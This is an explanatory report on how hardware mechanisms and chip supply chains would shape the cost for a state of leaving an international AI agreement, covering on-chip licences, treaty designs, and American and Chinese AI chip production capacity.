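# Domestic chip manufacturing and the cost of leaving an AI agreement

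## What is a hardware-based exit cost, and how does chip supply limit it?

Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how states develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Several proposals would penalize a state for leaving by locking its AI chips or cutting off its supply of new ones. The hardware exit cost is the computing power that a state loses by leaving, together with whatever depended on that computing power. No such agreement is in force, and the locks are mostly designs on paper, but the designs show where the exit cost would come from and what would limit it. The main limit is manufacturing, because a state that can make its own AI chips can replace the ones it loses.

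### Why the proposals govern chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for training AI models (building them from data) and running them. Examples include Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors and Huawei's Ascend chips. Ordinary processors can do the same arithmetic but use far more electricity.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, needs these chips in bulk. One chip would take far too long to train such a model, so developers split the work across thousands of chips joined by very fast links. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth in computing power behind the largest training runs at more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade. It gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as a typical scale for a frontier developer. The H100 dates from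 2022 and newer chips are more powerful, but it is still used as a unit of measurement. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.

AI models also need data and algorithms, but people can copy these and send them abroad unseen. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, identify chips as the easiest ingredient to place under controls that other states can check, because chips are physical objects. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs use enough power to be noticed, that sellers can deny chips to a buyer, and that the number of computing operations gives a rough measure of what a model can do.

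O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them would barely affect phones or cars. A few firms also dominate production: Nvidia in design, TSMC of Taiwan in fabrication, and ASML of the Netherlands in some of the machines used in fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers). The proposals depend on this concentration because a treaty can put a lock in every new AI chip only while its members control the places that make them.

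### How hardware could make leaving costly

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or attached to a chip that reports or restricts the chip's use. O'Gara and colleagues describe four kinds:

- signed records of the work a chip has done;
- checks on how many chips form a cluster;
- checks on where a chip is;
- licences without which a chip will not run properly.

Hardware-based exit costs come from mechanisms that restrict chip use and from suppliers that stop providing chips to a state that leaves the agreement. A mechanism that only reports chip use adds no exit cost, because it takes nothing away from that state.

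The simplest restriction is an operating licence, a signed and expiring permission. In the designs that O'Gara and colleagues review, it works like this:

1. An issuing authority writes a small digital file that names one chip and allows it a set amount of computation. The authority signs the file with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key, which sits in memory that the owner cannot alter. A serial number stops the owner from using an old licence twice.
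3. A meter on the chip counts the work done, for example in clock cycles.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until a new licence arrives.

Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed AI chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already sells similar licences, which unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

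A chip's owner controls what information reaches it, and so could block a "stop" signal but could not forge a licence renewal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that letting a licence lapse is the only reliable way to switch a chip off from a distance. Relying on expiry also delays the cost of leaving, since a departing state can use up whatever licences it still holds. A state that planned its exit would want to hoard them. Harack and colleagues suggest tying each renewal to a fresh cryptographic challenge that the chip itself must answer, so that nobody can collect renewals early.

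The size of the exit cost depends on who issues the licences. If a state licenses its own chips and others only observe, it can leave and keep all its hardware running, as Harack and colleagues point out. If the other parties issue the licences, the departing state's chips stop working. A third arrangement splits the signing key among several states so that none can issue a licence alone. If every state has to sign, any one of them can block the licences for everyone else's chips. Petrie and colleagues mention a version in which any one government from an agreed group can sign. Under that rule, a single friendly government could keep a departing state's chips running.

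A more ambitious design would prevent any one state from changing the rules its chips enforce. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor", through which all data and instructions to and from the AI chip would pass. If someone opens the enclosure, it erases the chip's secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently ruin the chip. The guarantee processor accepts new rules only when an agreed set of states has signed them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add a time limit, so that each version of the chip's built-in software lasts, say, three months, and then the chip locks unless its owner installs a newly signed version. If a state left the agreement, its chips would still enforce the old rules and would later stop working.

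Two details could reduce the exit cost considerably. Aarne and Petrie consider letting a minority of the signatories, or even one, extend the life of the current version, so that a dispute over new rules does not shut down everyone's chips. A departing state with that power could keep its chips running, but still under the old rules. A locked chip might also still allow some work, such as small computations or running models that the parties have already approved as safe. The state would then lose its ability to develop frontier models but keep much of its everyday AI.

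Suppliers can also impose an exit cost without any special feature on the chip, by stopping sales of new chips and spare parts and no longer providing software updates. American export controls on AI chips, in place since October 2022, already work this way against states outside any agreement. This does damage more slowly than a lapsed licence would, but AI chips fail often enough that a large cluster needs regular replacements. States could also deliberately place some of their chips abroad. Harack and colleagues describe jointly controlled data centres in neutral countries, where a state's chips would be at risk if it left the agreement.

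### Verification-based and ruleset-based agreements

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of agreement, and the exit cost differs sharply between them. In a verification-based agreement, the chips' work can be verified, but the hardware does not block anything. Suppose the members agree not to train any model with more than a certain number of operations. The guarantee processors in a data centre sign records of each chip's work and combine them into one claim that the model stayed under the limit. Other states can check the claim without learning the exact number of operations or anything about the model's design. The owner could still start a larger run, but the other members would notice the missing proof and respond, most likely by abandoning the limit themselves.

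In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the limit on training. The guarantee processor blocks any training run above the threshold unless, for example, the model has passed certain safety checks. No state can change this rule alone.

A state that leaves a verification-based agreement keeps every chip in full working order. Its hardware exit cost is zero on the day it leaves and rises only if suppliers stop selling to it. A state that leaves a ruleset-based agreement keeps its machines but cannot use them for the purpose it left to pursue.

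Aarne and Petrie lean toward the view that verification-based agreements are more durable overall, even though ruleset-based ones have a higher exit cost. When a state breaks a verification-based agreement, the others can respond immediately because their chips are unrestricted too. Under a ruleset-based agreement, a state that gets around the ruleset gains a lead while its rivals work out how to free their own chips. A high exit cost is therefore only one of several sources of stability, and it can weaken the others.

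### Open withdrawal and secret violation

In an open withdrawal, a state announces that it is leaving, and the others can immediately stop issuing it licences and selling it chips. In a secret violation, the state breaks the rules while remaining a member and keeps receiving licences and imports. It might tamper with some of its chips, report others as lost in transit and move them to a hidden data centre, or manufacture chips without the mechanism.

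An exit cost deters members from withdrawing but does little to prevent secret violations, because a violator doesn't face that cost until it is caught. A very high exit cost might even push an unhappy member to cheat rather than leave. Detecting secret violations is a job for inspections, chip registries and intelligence services.

Secret violation and open withdrawal also require different things of the hardware. Ansari argues that governance chips need not be impossible to break as long as tampering leaves traces, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspections aim to reveal the diversion of nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it. This seems right for secret violation, but it fails for open withdrawal, because the state has already announced its exit and does not care whether its tampering is detected. The locks would then have to withstand a government that has specialised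 laboratories and can keep the chips for as long as it likes.

Ansari's analysis gives some reason to think that good locks could hold. A state can open and modify individual chips, but doing so thousands of times is economically implausible. The greater danger is a flaw that can be exploited on every chip at once. Aarne and Petrie find it hard to rule out a software vulnerability of that sort, and Ansari worries about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture. Harack and colleagues note that a lock on a whole rack of chips might be easy to remove, while one inside the chip could be extremely hard to get around.

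When a state leaves the agreement or cheats on it, the other states have a response window, the time in which they can act before that state's advantage becomes decisive. A cost that only slows the state down may still be worth imposing if it lengthens that window.

### How mature the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The deployable ones are mostly familiar administrative tools, such as physical inspections, monitoring of electricity use and export controls. Software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its replies is rated near-term. On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches still require research and development. Cryptography that would let several states jointly control training runs is speculative and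 has no prototype. So the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and classified work may be further along.

| What would impose the exit cost | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and monitoring of fabs | Deployable in part; a full system near-term |
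| Expiring licences that the hardware enforces | Requires research and development |
| Off-switches inside the chip | Requires research and development |
| Remote disabling by other states | Requires research and development; politically speculative |

The H100 already has some of the groundwork for on-chip mechanisms, including counters that track its operations, keys fused in at the factory, and a start-up check that accepts only signed software. However, the counters were meant for debugging, and the security features were meant for clouds shared by many customers. Those features do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack, which a state that holds the chips is well placed to carry out. Ansari cites an earlier estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. On that estimate, if work began in 2026,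 the mechanisms would be in wide use by the early to mid-2030s.

Meanwhile, factories are producing growing numbers of AI chips without such a mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues warn that this stock of chips becomes harder to govern the longer development takes, and they especially value mechanisms that owners could retrofit to existing chips. Unlocked chips reduce a state's exit cost because they need no licence, so the state can keep using those it owned when it joined the agreement after it leaves.

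### Stock and flow

A state's computing power at any moment comes from the stock of chips installed in its data centres. New chips add to this stock, while breakdowns and ageing reduce it. Licences and rulesets affect the chips already installed, while supply cut-offs affect the flow of new ones.

An importing state gets its AI chips from abroad and cannot make them. If it leaves the agreement, its locked chips can stop working and it can lose its supply of new ones. A producing state can make usable AI chips in quantity, even if they are less advanced than the best available. If it leaves, it also loses its locked chips, but its fabs can start making chips without locks.

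Suppose a state has a million H100-equivalents, all locked, and its fabs can add 250,000 unlocked ones a year. Ignoring breakdowns, it would return to its old level of computing power four years after leaving the agreement, with the shortfall shrinking every month the fabs run. An importing state in the same position would never recover. The producing state still loses by leaving, because it has less computing power than before for years. If it had stayed, it would probably have kept buying better chips from abroad and would own far more than a million by the end of those four years.

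A state can have fabs without having independent production, which means making AI chips without any input that other parties to the agreement could withhold. These inputs include lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns, and deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. If a state with fabs imports these inputs, its fabs may slow down after it leaves the agreement.

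A state that can refill its stock with unlocked chips therefore faces only a limited and temporary exit cost. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states with independent production could leave a ruleset-based agreement gradually. Hardware locks may mainly bind states that import their chips, and these are seldom the states that other members worry about most. The locks might also weaken their own effect, because a leading state that expects others to hold the keys to its computers has a reason to build fabs outside their control.

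## What does it take to make AI chips without foreign help, and which states can?

Making an AI chip takes a fab, design software, very pure materials, hundreds of specialised machines, stacked memory and a packaging plant to join the pieces. Firms in about half a dozen countries control most of this production, and in December 2026 no state could do all of it at home. The United States and South Korea come closest. American firms lead in design and in most kinds of machine, while Korean firms can make both the processor and the memory but import much of their equipment.

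How soon a supply cut-off reduces output depends on whether the fab uses up the missing input. Stocks of chemicals and memory run out in weeks or months. Installed machines keep working, so losing their supplier immediately blocks expansion but reduces output only as parts wear out.

### The production chain

Large American companies do most of the design work. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the share of the largest, Nvidia, at about 86 per cent of AI accelerators. Engineers cannot place tens of billions of transistors by hand, so they rely on design software. Three firms hold 74 per cent of the market for this software, and the two biggest, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. A state that lost the software could keep making chips it had already designed, because the fab holds the finished patterns. Designing new chips would be much harder, especially for a new manufacturing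 process, because the software has to match the process closely.

Fabs make chips from silicon wafers, polished discs 30 centimetres across. Five firms supply 90 per cent of them, and the two largest are Japanese. Japanese firms also lead in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern. Fabs use both every day and would stop soon after losing them completely, but a partial cut-off does much less harm. When Japan tightened exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Korean fabs kept running on reserves, other suppliers and the licences that Japan still granted.

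China dominates the raw materials further back in the chain, producing about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and 87 per cent of its silicon metal. Akimitsu points out that higher prices for such inputs hardly matter. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would add about 0.1 per cent to that cost. The danger is losing the supply. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. Still, gallium probably gives China less leverage over AI than the 99 per cent suggests, because the processor itself is silicon and gallium goes mainly into power electronics and the lasers in optical links.

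ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. Without EUV, a fab can still print fairly fine patterns, as China has done, by exposing each layer several times on a DUV machine, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. Fabs also use machines that lay down thin films, etch them and inspect the result. Five firms account for 70 per cent of all fab equipment: ASML, the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

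A fab uses these machines to make the processor, which the industry calls logic to distinguish it from memory. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic. The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It estimate that most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process, the five-nanometre generation, and that only two or three plants can run it. (The nanometre figure names a generation of technology and no longer measures anything on the chip.) Losing access to these plants would end production of most current designs, because engineers must rework a design to move it to another company's process. A state could not replace the plants in secret either. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that a fab able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide, and expect this to hold for the next few years.

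The processor also needs fast memory. A chip running a language model reads the model's parameters from memory again and again as it generates text, so slow memory leaves the processor idle. HBM is fast enough to prevent this, but only SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it in large volumes. A state without HBM could use ordinary graphics memory, as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 does. That chip's memory moves about 1.8 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B200, which uses HBM. Such a chip is usable for AI but much less efficient for the largest models.

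Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory. According to I-Connect007, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, contain two large processor dies (bare pieces of silicon) and eight HBM stacks. TSMC, which does roughly 90 per cent of this kind of packaging worldwide, connects them with a technology called CoWoS. A state that lost access to packaging could not combine its processors and memory, even if both were good.

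Testing and server assembly come last. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States sell most of the testing machines. According to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), Nvidia's annual report lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors. Hon Hai and Wistron are Taiwanese, but a state could replace server assembly much more easily than any earlier step in the chain, because it needs skilled labour and ordinary factory space. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that suppliers of data-centre components already work in countries such as Mexico.

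Akimitsu uses a standard index of market concentration to compare the steps. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a market with a single seller scores 10,000. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Step | Who holds it (2025 market data) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, 86% | – |
| Design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
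| Silicon wafers | Five firms, 90% | – |
| Fab machines of all kinds | Five firms, 70% | – |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced logic | Taiwan, 92% (older data) | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest firm, 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |

The 92 per cent figure for logic comes from a 2021 source, published before TSMC opened a fab in the United States, so it is probably a little too high now.

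For an agreement between states, the nationality of the firms matters more than their number. SK hynix has 57 per cent of the HBM market, and the concentration index of 4,174 implies that the other two makers have just over a fifth each. One of them, Samsung, is also Korean, so Korean firms hold nearly four-fifths of the market. American and Japanese firms make most fab machines other than lithography tools, so their governments could together block most new fabs anywhere.

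### Which states hold which steps

The OECD estimates that five economies produce about three-quarters of the chip industry's value added, but it warns that such totals can hide much tighter control over single products. The table below therefore treats each production step separately. Its entries describe what happens on a state's own territory, regardless of who owns the plant.

| State | Design and software | Fab machines | Advanced logic | HBM | Advanced packaging |
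|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leads | Leads, except in lithography | One TSMC fab, plus Intel | Little or none | Intel, on a small scale |
| South Korea | Some design | Some | Second to Taiwan | Leads | Some |
| Taiwan | Strong design | Few | Leads | Some, at Micron's plants | Leads |
| Japan | Some design | Strong, but no EUV | Starting up | Some, at Micron's plants | Mostly materials and machines |
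| Netherlands | Little | Sole maker of EUV | None | None | None |
| China | Strong design | Partial | Behind the frontier | Early | Partial |
| Gulf states | None | None | None | None | None |
| India | Many design engineers | None | None | None | None |
| Rest of Europe | Some | Key parts, such as optics | Intel's fab in Ireland | None | Little |

The Gulf states can pay for AI chips and power them but make no part of them. India has many chip designers, mostly employed by foreign companies, and its first fabs will make much older kinds of chip. Most European states also import every AI chip they use, but the German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines. A government that can withhold those mirrors has some influence over everyone's fabs, even though it can't make AI chips itself.

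The Netherlands has much more influence of this kind but is almost as far from producing an AI chip. It has the sole maker of EUV machines but no fab that could use one to make processors. Japan is further along. It makes wafers, chemicals and chipmaking machines, hosts one of Micron's memory plants, and has a start-up, Rapidus, that is trying to bring an advanced logic fab into production.

Taiwan makes and packages most of the world's AI processors. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts more than 90 per cent of TSMC's total capacity and 87 per cent of its staff on the island. TSMC is also adding packaging capacity there, with three more plants planned at a site in Chiayi where two are already in mass production, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. No other state can make frontier chips at scale without Taiwan. But Taiwan imports the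 machines, most of the HBM and nearly all of its energy, so it could not make them at scale for long without other states.

South Korea deserves more attention as a possible independent producer. Samsung alone makes advanced logic and HBM and packages them together, all within South Korea. Nvidia lists both Samsung and TSMC as processor suppliers. Samsung's logic business is far smaller than TSMC's, and its fabs depend on Dutch, American and Japanese machines. But if those machines kept running, South Korea could produce complete AI chips sooner than the United States.

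### What the United States can make at home

In December 2026 the United States could make large numbers of processor dies for AI chips, but it needed Taiwanese packaging and memory from Asia to turn them into finished chips in quantity.

Most of the dies come from TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC lists six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre in its current plans, and in July 2026 it said it would build several more. Only one fab is producing. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the state of the site in early December:

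- The first fab has made four-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024.
- The second has a finished building, and TSMC aims for volume production of three-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027.
- The third should reach volume production by the end of the decade.
- The fifth broke ground on 4 December and has no production date.

The fourth was at the stage of site preparation in July, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

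The City of Phoenix describes the working fab's yields (the share of dies that function) as comparable to those in Taiwan. TSMC's original plan, from 2020, was for 20,000 wafers a month. An AI processor die can be almost as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so a wafer holds about 60. If two-thirds of them worked and each chip needed two, the fab could supply dies for roughly 400,000 Blackwell-class chips a month if it made nothing else. But it has other customers, and Apple alone expects more than 100 million (much smaller) chips from it in 2026. Even a fraction of the estimate would be a substantial supply of AI processors, though Blackwell is already a generation old, and Nvidia designed its newer Rubin chips for the three-nanometre process.

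Intel offers a second source of advanced logic chips. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, reported in November that yields had reached 70 per cent on Intel's newest process, which the company uses mainly for its own laptop and server processors. The yield on a small die is a poor guide to the yield on a large AI die, because a bigger area is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, a die seven times as large would have a yield of 0.7 to the seventh power, or about 8 per cent. Designers can improve on this by splitting the processor into smaller dies or switching off faulty sections, and Nvidia does both to some extent. Still, Intel has yet to show that it could replace TSMC for AI chips.

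The largest gap is memory. Micron, the only American maker of HBM, has made it mainly in Japan and Taiwan, so the United States appears to have almost no domestic HBM production. Micron plans to bring some of the work to America. SK hynix plans a plant in Indiana that would stack and package HBM from 2028, but it would depend on memory dies from Korea.

Packaging is closer to a solution. In July 2026, Saleem reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that Arizona had produced its first dies for the GB300, a Blackwell chip, but that they still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging. Nellis and Cherney reported for Reuters in April that the packaging company Amkor expects to start production in Arizona by early 2028, and that TSMC intends to offer CoWoS packaging there before 2029.

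Intel could be the first to package advanced AI chips in the United States. Its EMIB technology connects dies through small silicon bridges, and it already has a packaging plant in New Mexico. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) calls Intel the only credible alternative to TSMC, whose CoWoS lines have no free capacity until after 2027. The reported order, for Google's own AI chips, is for 2028. *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that Intel said in December it had begun making the first batches of a new, larger package for AI chips and had validated HBM from all three suppliers for it. Intel has yet to show that it can make this package in volume, and it is also expanding its packaging in Malaysia, so chips ordered from Intel could be packaged there instead.

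If these plans stay on schedule, the United States would have logic and packaging plants at home by about 2029, though HBM production would still be partly abroad. This is plainly the goal of American policy. An agreement that relied on Taiwanese packaging to deter the United States from leaving might therefore lose that deterrent within a few years.

### No state has the whole chain

Aarne and Petrie remarked in a 2025 footnote, without going through the steps, that no single state had a full domestic supply chain for frontier chips. That is still true at the end of 2026. Even if every plant in Arizona were running, American fabs would still need EUV machines from the Netherlands and wafers and photoresist from Japan. The Netherlands, whose one indispensable step is building the EUV machines, also depends on other countries. ASML needs mirrors from Germany and builds the light sources in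 San Diego, which gives Washington a say over where the machines go.

The remark is only about *frontier* chips. A state that accepts slower chips and lower yields can do without some foreign inputs, starting with EUV. The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, argue that the narrow supply chain makes chip production feasible to monitor, but they concede that China has its own emerging supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips. This weaker kind of independence may be enough for a state leaving an agreement, because it needs chips good enough to continue its AI programme, which is easier than matching Nvidia.

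This also applies only to states acting alone. Together, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands have nearly the whole supply chain, apart from some raw materials. If the United States left an agreement and these partners kept supplying it, its dependence on them would do it no harm. They might well do so, since several of them rely on American military protection. China has no comparable group of suppliers. The same treaty terms could therefore threaten China with a real loss of supply, while the threat to the United States would be largely theoretical. Chinese negotiators would presumably notice this difference.

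As a remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest deliberately spreading out the supply chain so that no state *or bloc* could make chips alone. Today, that would mean giving China, or states close to it, control of a step that the American side cannot do without. China's hold on refined minerals is a start, but a state can stockpile gallium much more easily than HBM, which goes out of date. The United States would also have to stop bringing production home, and nothing in its current policy suggests that it will.

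### Why a producing state is still exposed

A state with working fabs may still depend on the companies that built the machines in them. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts. It makes light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. The tin slowly dirties the mirror that collects the light, so technicians have to clean or replace the mirror. Etching machines wear out some of their parts within weeks or months. The makers keep engineers at their customers' fabs to do this work and supply replacement parts and software updates. When that support stops, machines spend more time idle and yields fall.

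In one well-known case, Lam Research and KLA withdrew their staff from YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, in October 2022, after the United States tightened its export controls. They also stopped supporting machines already in YMTC's fab. YMTC kept producing. Its engineers learned to do much of the maintenance, and it found other suppliers for some parts. Losing servicing therefore seems to degrade a fab gradually rather than shut it down. An EUV fab would probably suffer more, because only ASML and its suppliers make the critical parts, but no EUV fab has yet had to run without them.

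Expertise is harder to measure. TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan and sends experienced engineers to start up fabs elsewhere. If the United States seized the Arizona fabs after a break with Taiwan, it would have the machines and a trained local workforce. It could probably keep the existing process running for some time, but it would have more trouble moving on to the next one.

For these reasons, the draft superintelligence treaty would restrict sales of chipmaking machines more tightly than sales of chips. A chip is useful for a few years, while a fab can keep making new ones for much longer. The drafters worry especially about a state that joins, builds a supply chain with machines bought from other members, and then withdraws. A government planning this would want a large stock of spare parts before it left, so unusually large orders for them might be one of the few early signs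 visible to other members.

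## How close is China to making its own AI chips at scale?

China already makes more than a million AI chips a year, enough to count as a producing state, but it is far from making them independently. Its largest AI chip company, Huawei, relies on foreign memory for about two-fifths of the computing power it will ship in 2026, and Chinese fabs still depend on Dutch lithography machines to make advanced processors. If foreign supplies stopped, China could probably add between half a million and a million H100-equivalents in the following year, provided its fabs could still get chemicals and spare parts.

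### Output in 2025 and 2026

Huawei's Ascend line accounts for about half of Chinese AI chips by number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates Ascend output in 2025 at 800,000 units. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a similar figure of 812,000 from the Chinese outlet Guancha.

Estimates for 2026 differ more. Epoch AI's median is 1.5 million units, which is also how many Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. In 2025, Bloomberg's sources described a smaller plan, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Huawei would make about 600,000 of the older 910C chip and at most 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line, enough for about 800,000 chips at two dies each. Much of the difference may come from a newer Ascend chip that uses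 ordinary memory, which Huawei can get in much larger quantities than HBM.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power and Nvidia's at 23 million, from 5.9 million chips. By these estimates, Huawei ships about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 per cent as much computing power, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

Cambricon, the best-known Chinese specialist in AI chips, is much smaller than Huawei. It shipped about 116,000 units in 2025, according to Guancha, fewer than half as many as Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, which shipped 265,000. If Cambricon's chips were as powerful as the average 2026 Ascend, which is probably generous, its 2025 shipments would equal about 70,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip production at about 80 per cent, measured in computing power, which implies that national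 production in 2026 is roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

### Why a high market share can mean few chips

Forecasts of market share make China look much closer to self-sufficiency. In June 2026 the research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would take 56 per cent of the country's AI server market that year, and that chips designed by Chinese internet companies would take another 23 per cent (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). By August, TrendForce was projecting a 90 per cent share for domestic AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The investment bank Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2026.

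A higher domestic share doesn't necessarily mean that China has more AI chips, because the share also rises when foreign companies sell less. American export controls keep out Nvidia's best chips, and Beijing pushes Chinese buyers toward domestic ones. According to Guancha, China obtained about 4 million AI chips in 2025, of which Chinese companies made 1.64 million, or 41 per cent. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI chips to grow by more than 83 per cent in 2026. If shipments of all Chinese AI chips grew by 83 per cent, they would reach about 3 million. If those were 90 per cent of the market, the total would be 3.3 million chips. China's domestic share would have more than doubled, while the number of chips it obtained would have fallen by a sixth. These figures come from different counts, so the size of the fall is only a rough guide.

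Prices and waiting lists are better evidence, and they point to a shortage. Huawei recently raised the price of its best chip, the Ascend 950DT, by 60 per cent and blamed tight component supply, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's processors, expects supply for AI to stay tight through 2027, according to Pan and Baptista's Reuters report, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (2026).

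China's share of the world's installed AI chips is also small. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that attributes 1.12 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to China, or about 5.5 per cent. The true share could be higher, because the count includes many chips with small or unknown owners, some of whom may be Chinese. The 4 million chips in Guancha's figures for 2025 alone are hard to reconcile with this count unless many were too weak to qualify as frontier chips.

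### The Ascend 950 and Huawei's road map

Huawei's current generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slower memory and suits processing the prompts that users give a language model. The 950DT has HBM and is better at generating the model's answers.

Both versions of the 950 can perform 2 quadrillion operations a second at four-bit precision, a coarse number format that saves time and memory. Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion, nearly seven times as many. At eight-bit precision, the 950 is about half as fast as an H100. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, with the 950DT moving 4 terabytes a second and the B300 moving 8. This makes the 950DT more competitive for generating text than for training.

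On 17 September 2026 Huawei announced that it would release its next generation of AI chips early. The Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. Caijing's *华为轮值董事长汪涛：昇腾960芯片将于2027年Q1发布* (2026) puts the 960DT three quarters ahead of the previous plan and the 960PR one quarter ahead. The Ascend 970 should follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

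Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's performance lead over Huawei to reach 17.5 times in 2027, the ratio between Nvidia's new Rubin chip and the Ascend 950. Huawei says the 960 doubles the 950's performance, so a 960DT delivered by the earlier date would cut the gap to about nine times. That would still be wider than the gap between Nvidia's B300 and the 950.

It makes much less difference to China's total computing power. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same manufacturing process as the 950, so Huawei must get most of the improvement by putting more silicon into each chip. A chip with twice the silicon uses about twice as much of SMIC's output. Huawei admitted when it made the announcement that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

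Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its new system joins up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with every other at full speed, while traffic between distant chips in Huawei's system has to share links. Good software can keep most of the traffic local, but Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on an earlier Ascend, it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones to run the finished models. If China left an agreement that limits training, it would therefore rely on domestic chips for the work they currently do worst.

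### How many processors work

SMIC's best mass-production process, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to use repeated DUV exposures.

SMIC does not publish its yields. TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's N+3 process and concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that the process worked for phones but would give low yields on large AI chips.

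Huawei responded by shrinking the two dies in each chip, from about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70 per cent of phone dies of 137 square millimetres work. The same defect density would give yields of about 18 per cent for the 910C's dies and 35 per cent for the 950's. TechInsights' conclusion that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips looks too strong, because Huawei has been mass-producing the 950PR since early 2026. But with a yield of around a third, each working die would still be expensive to make.

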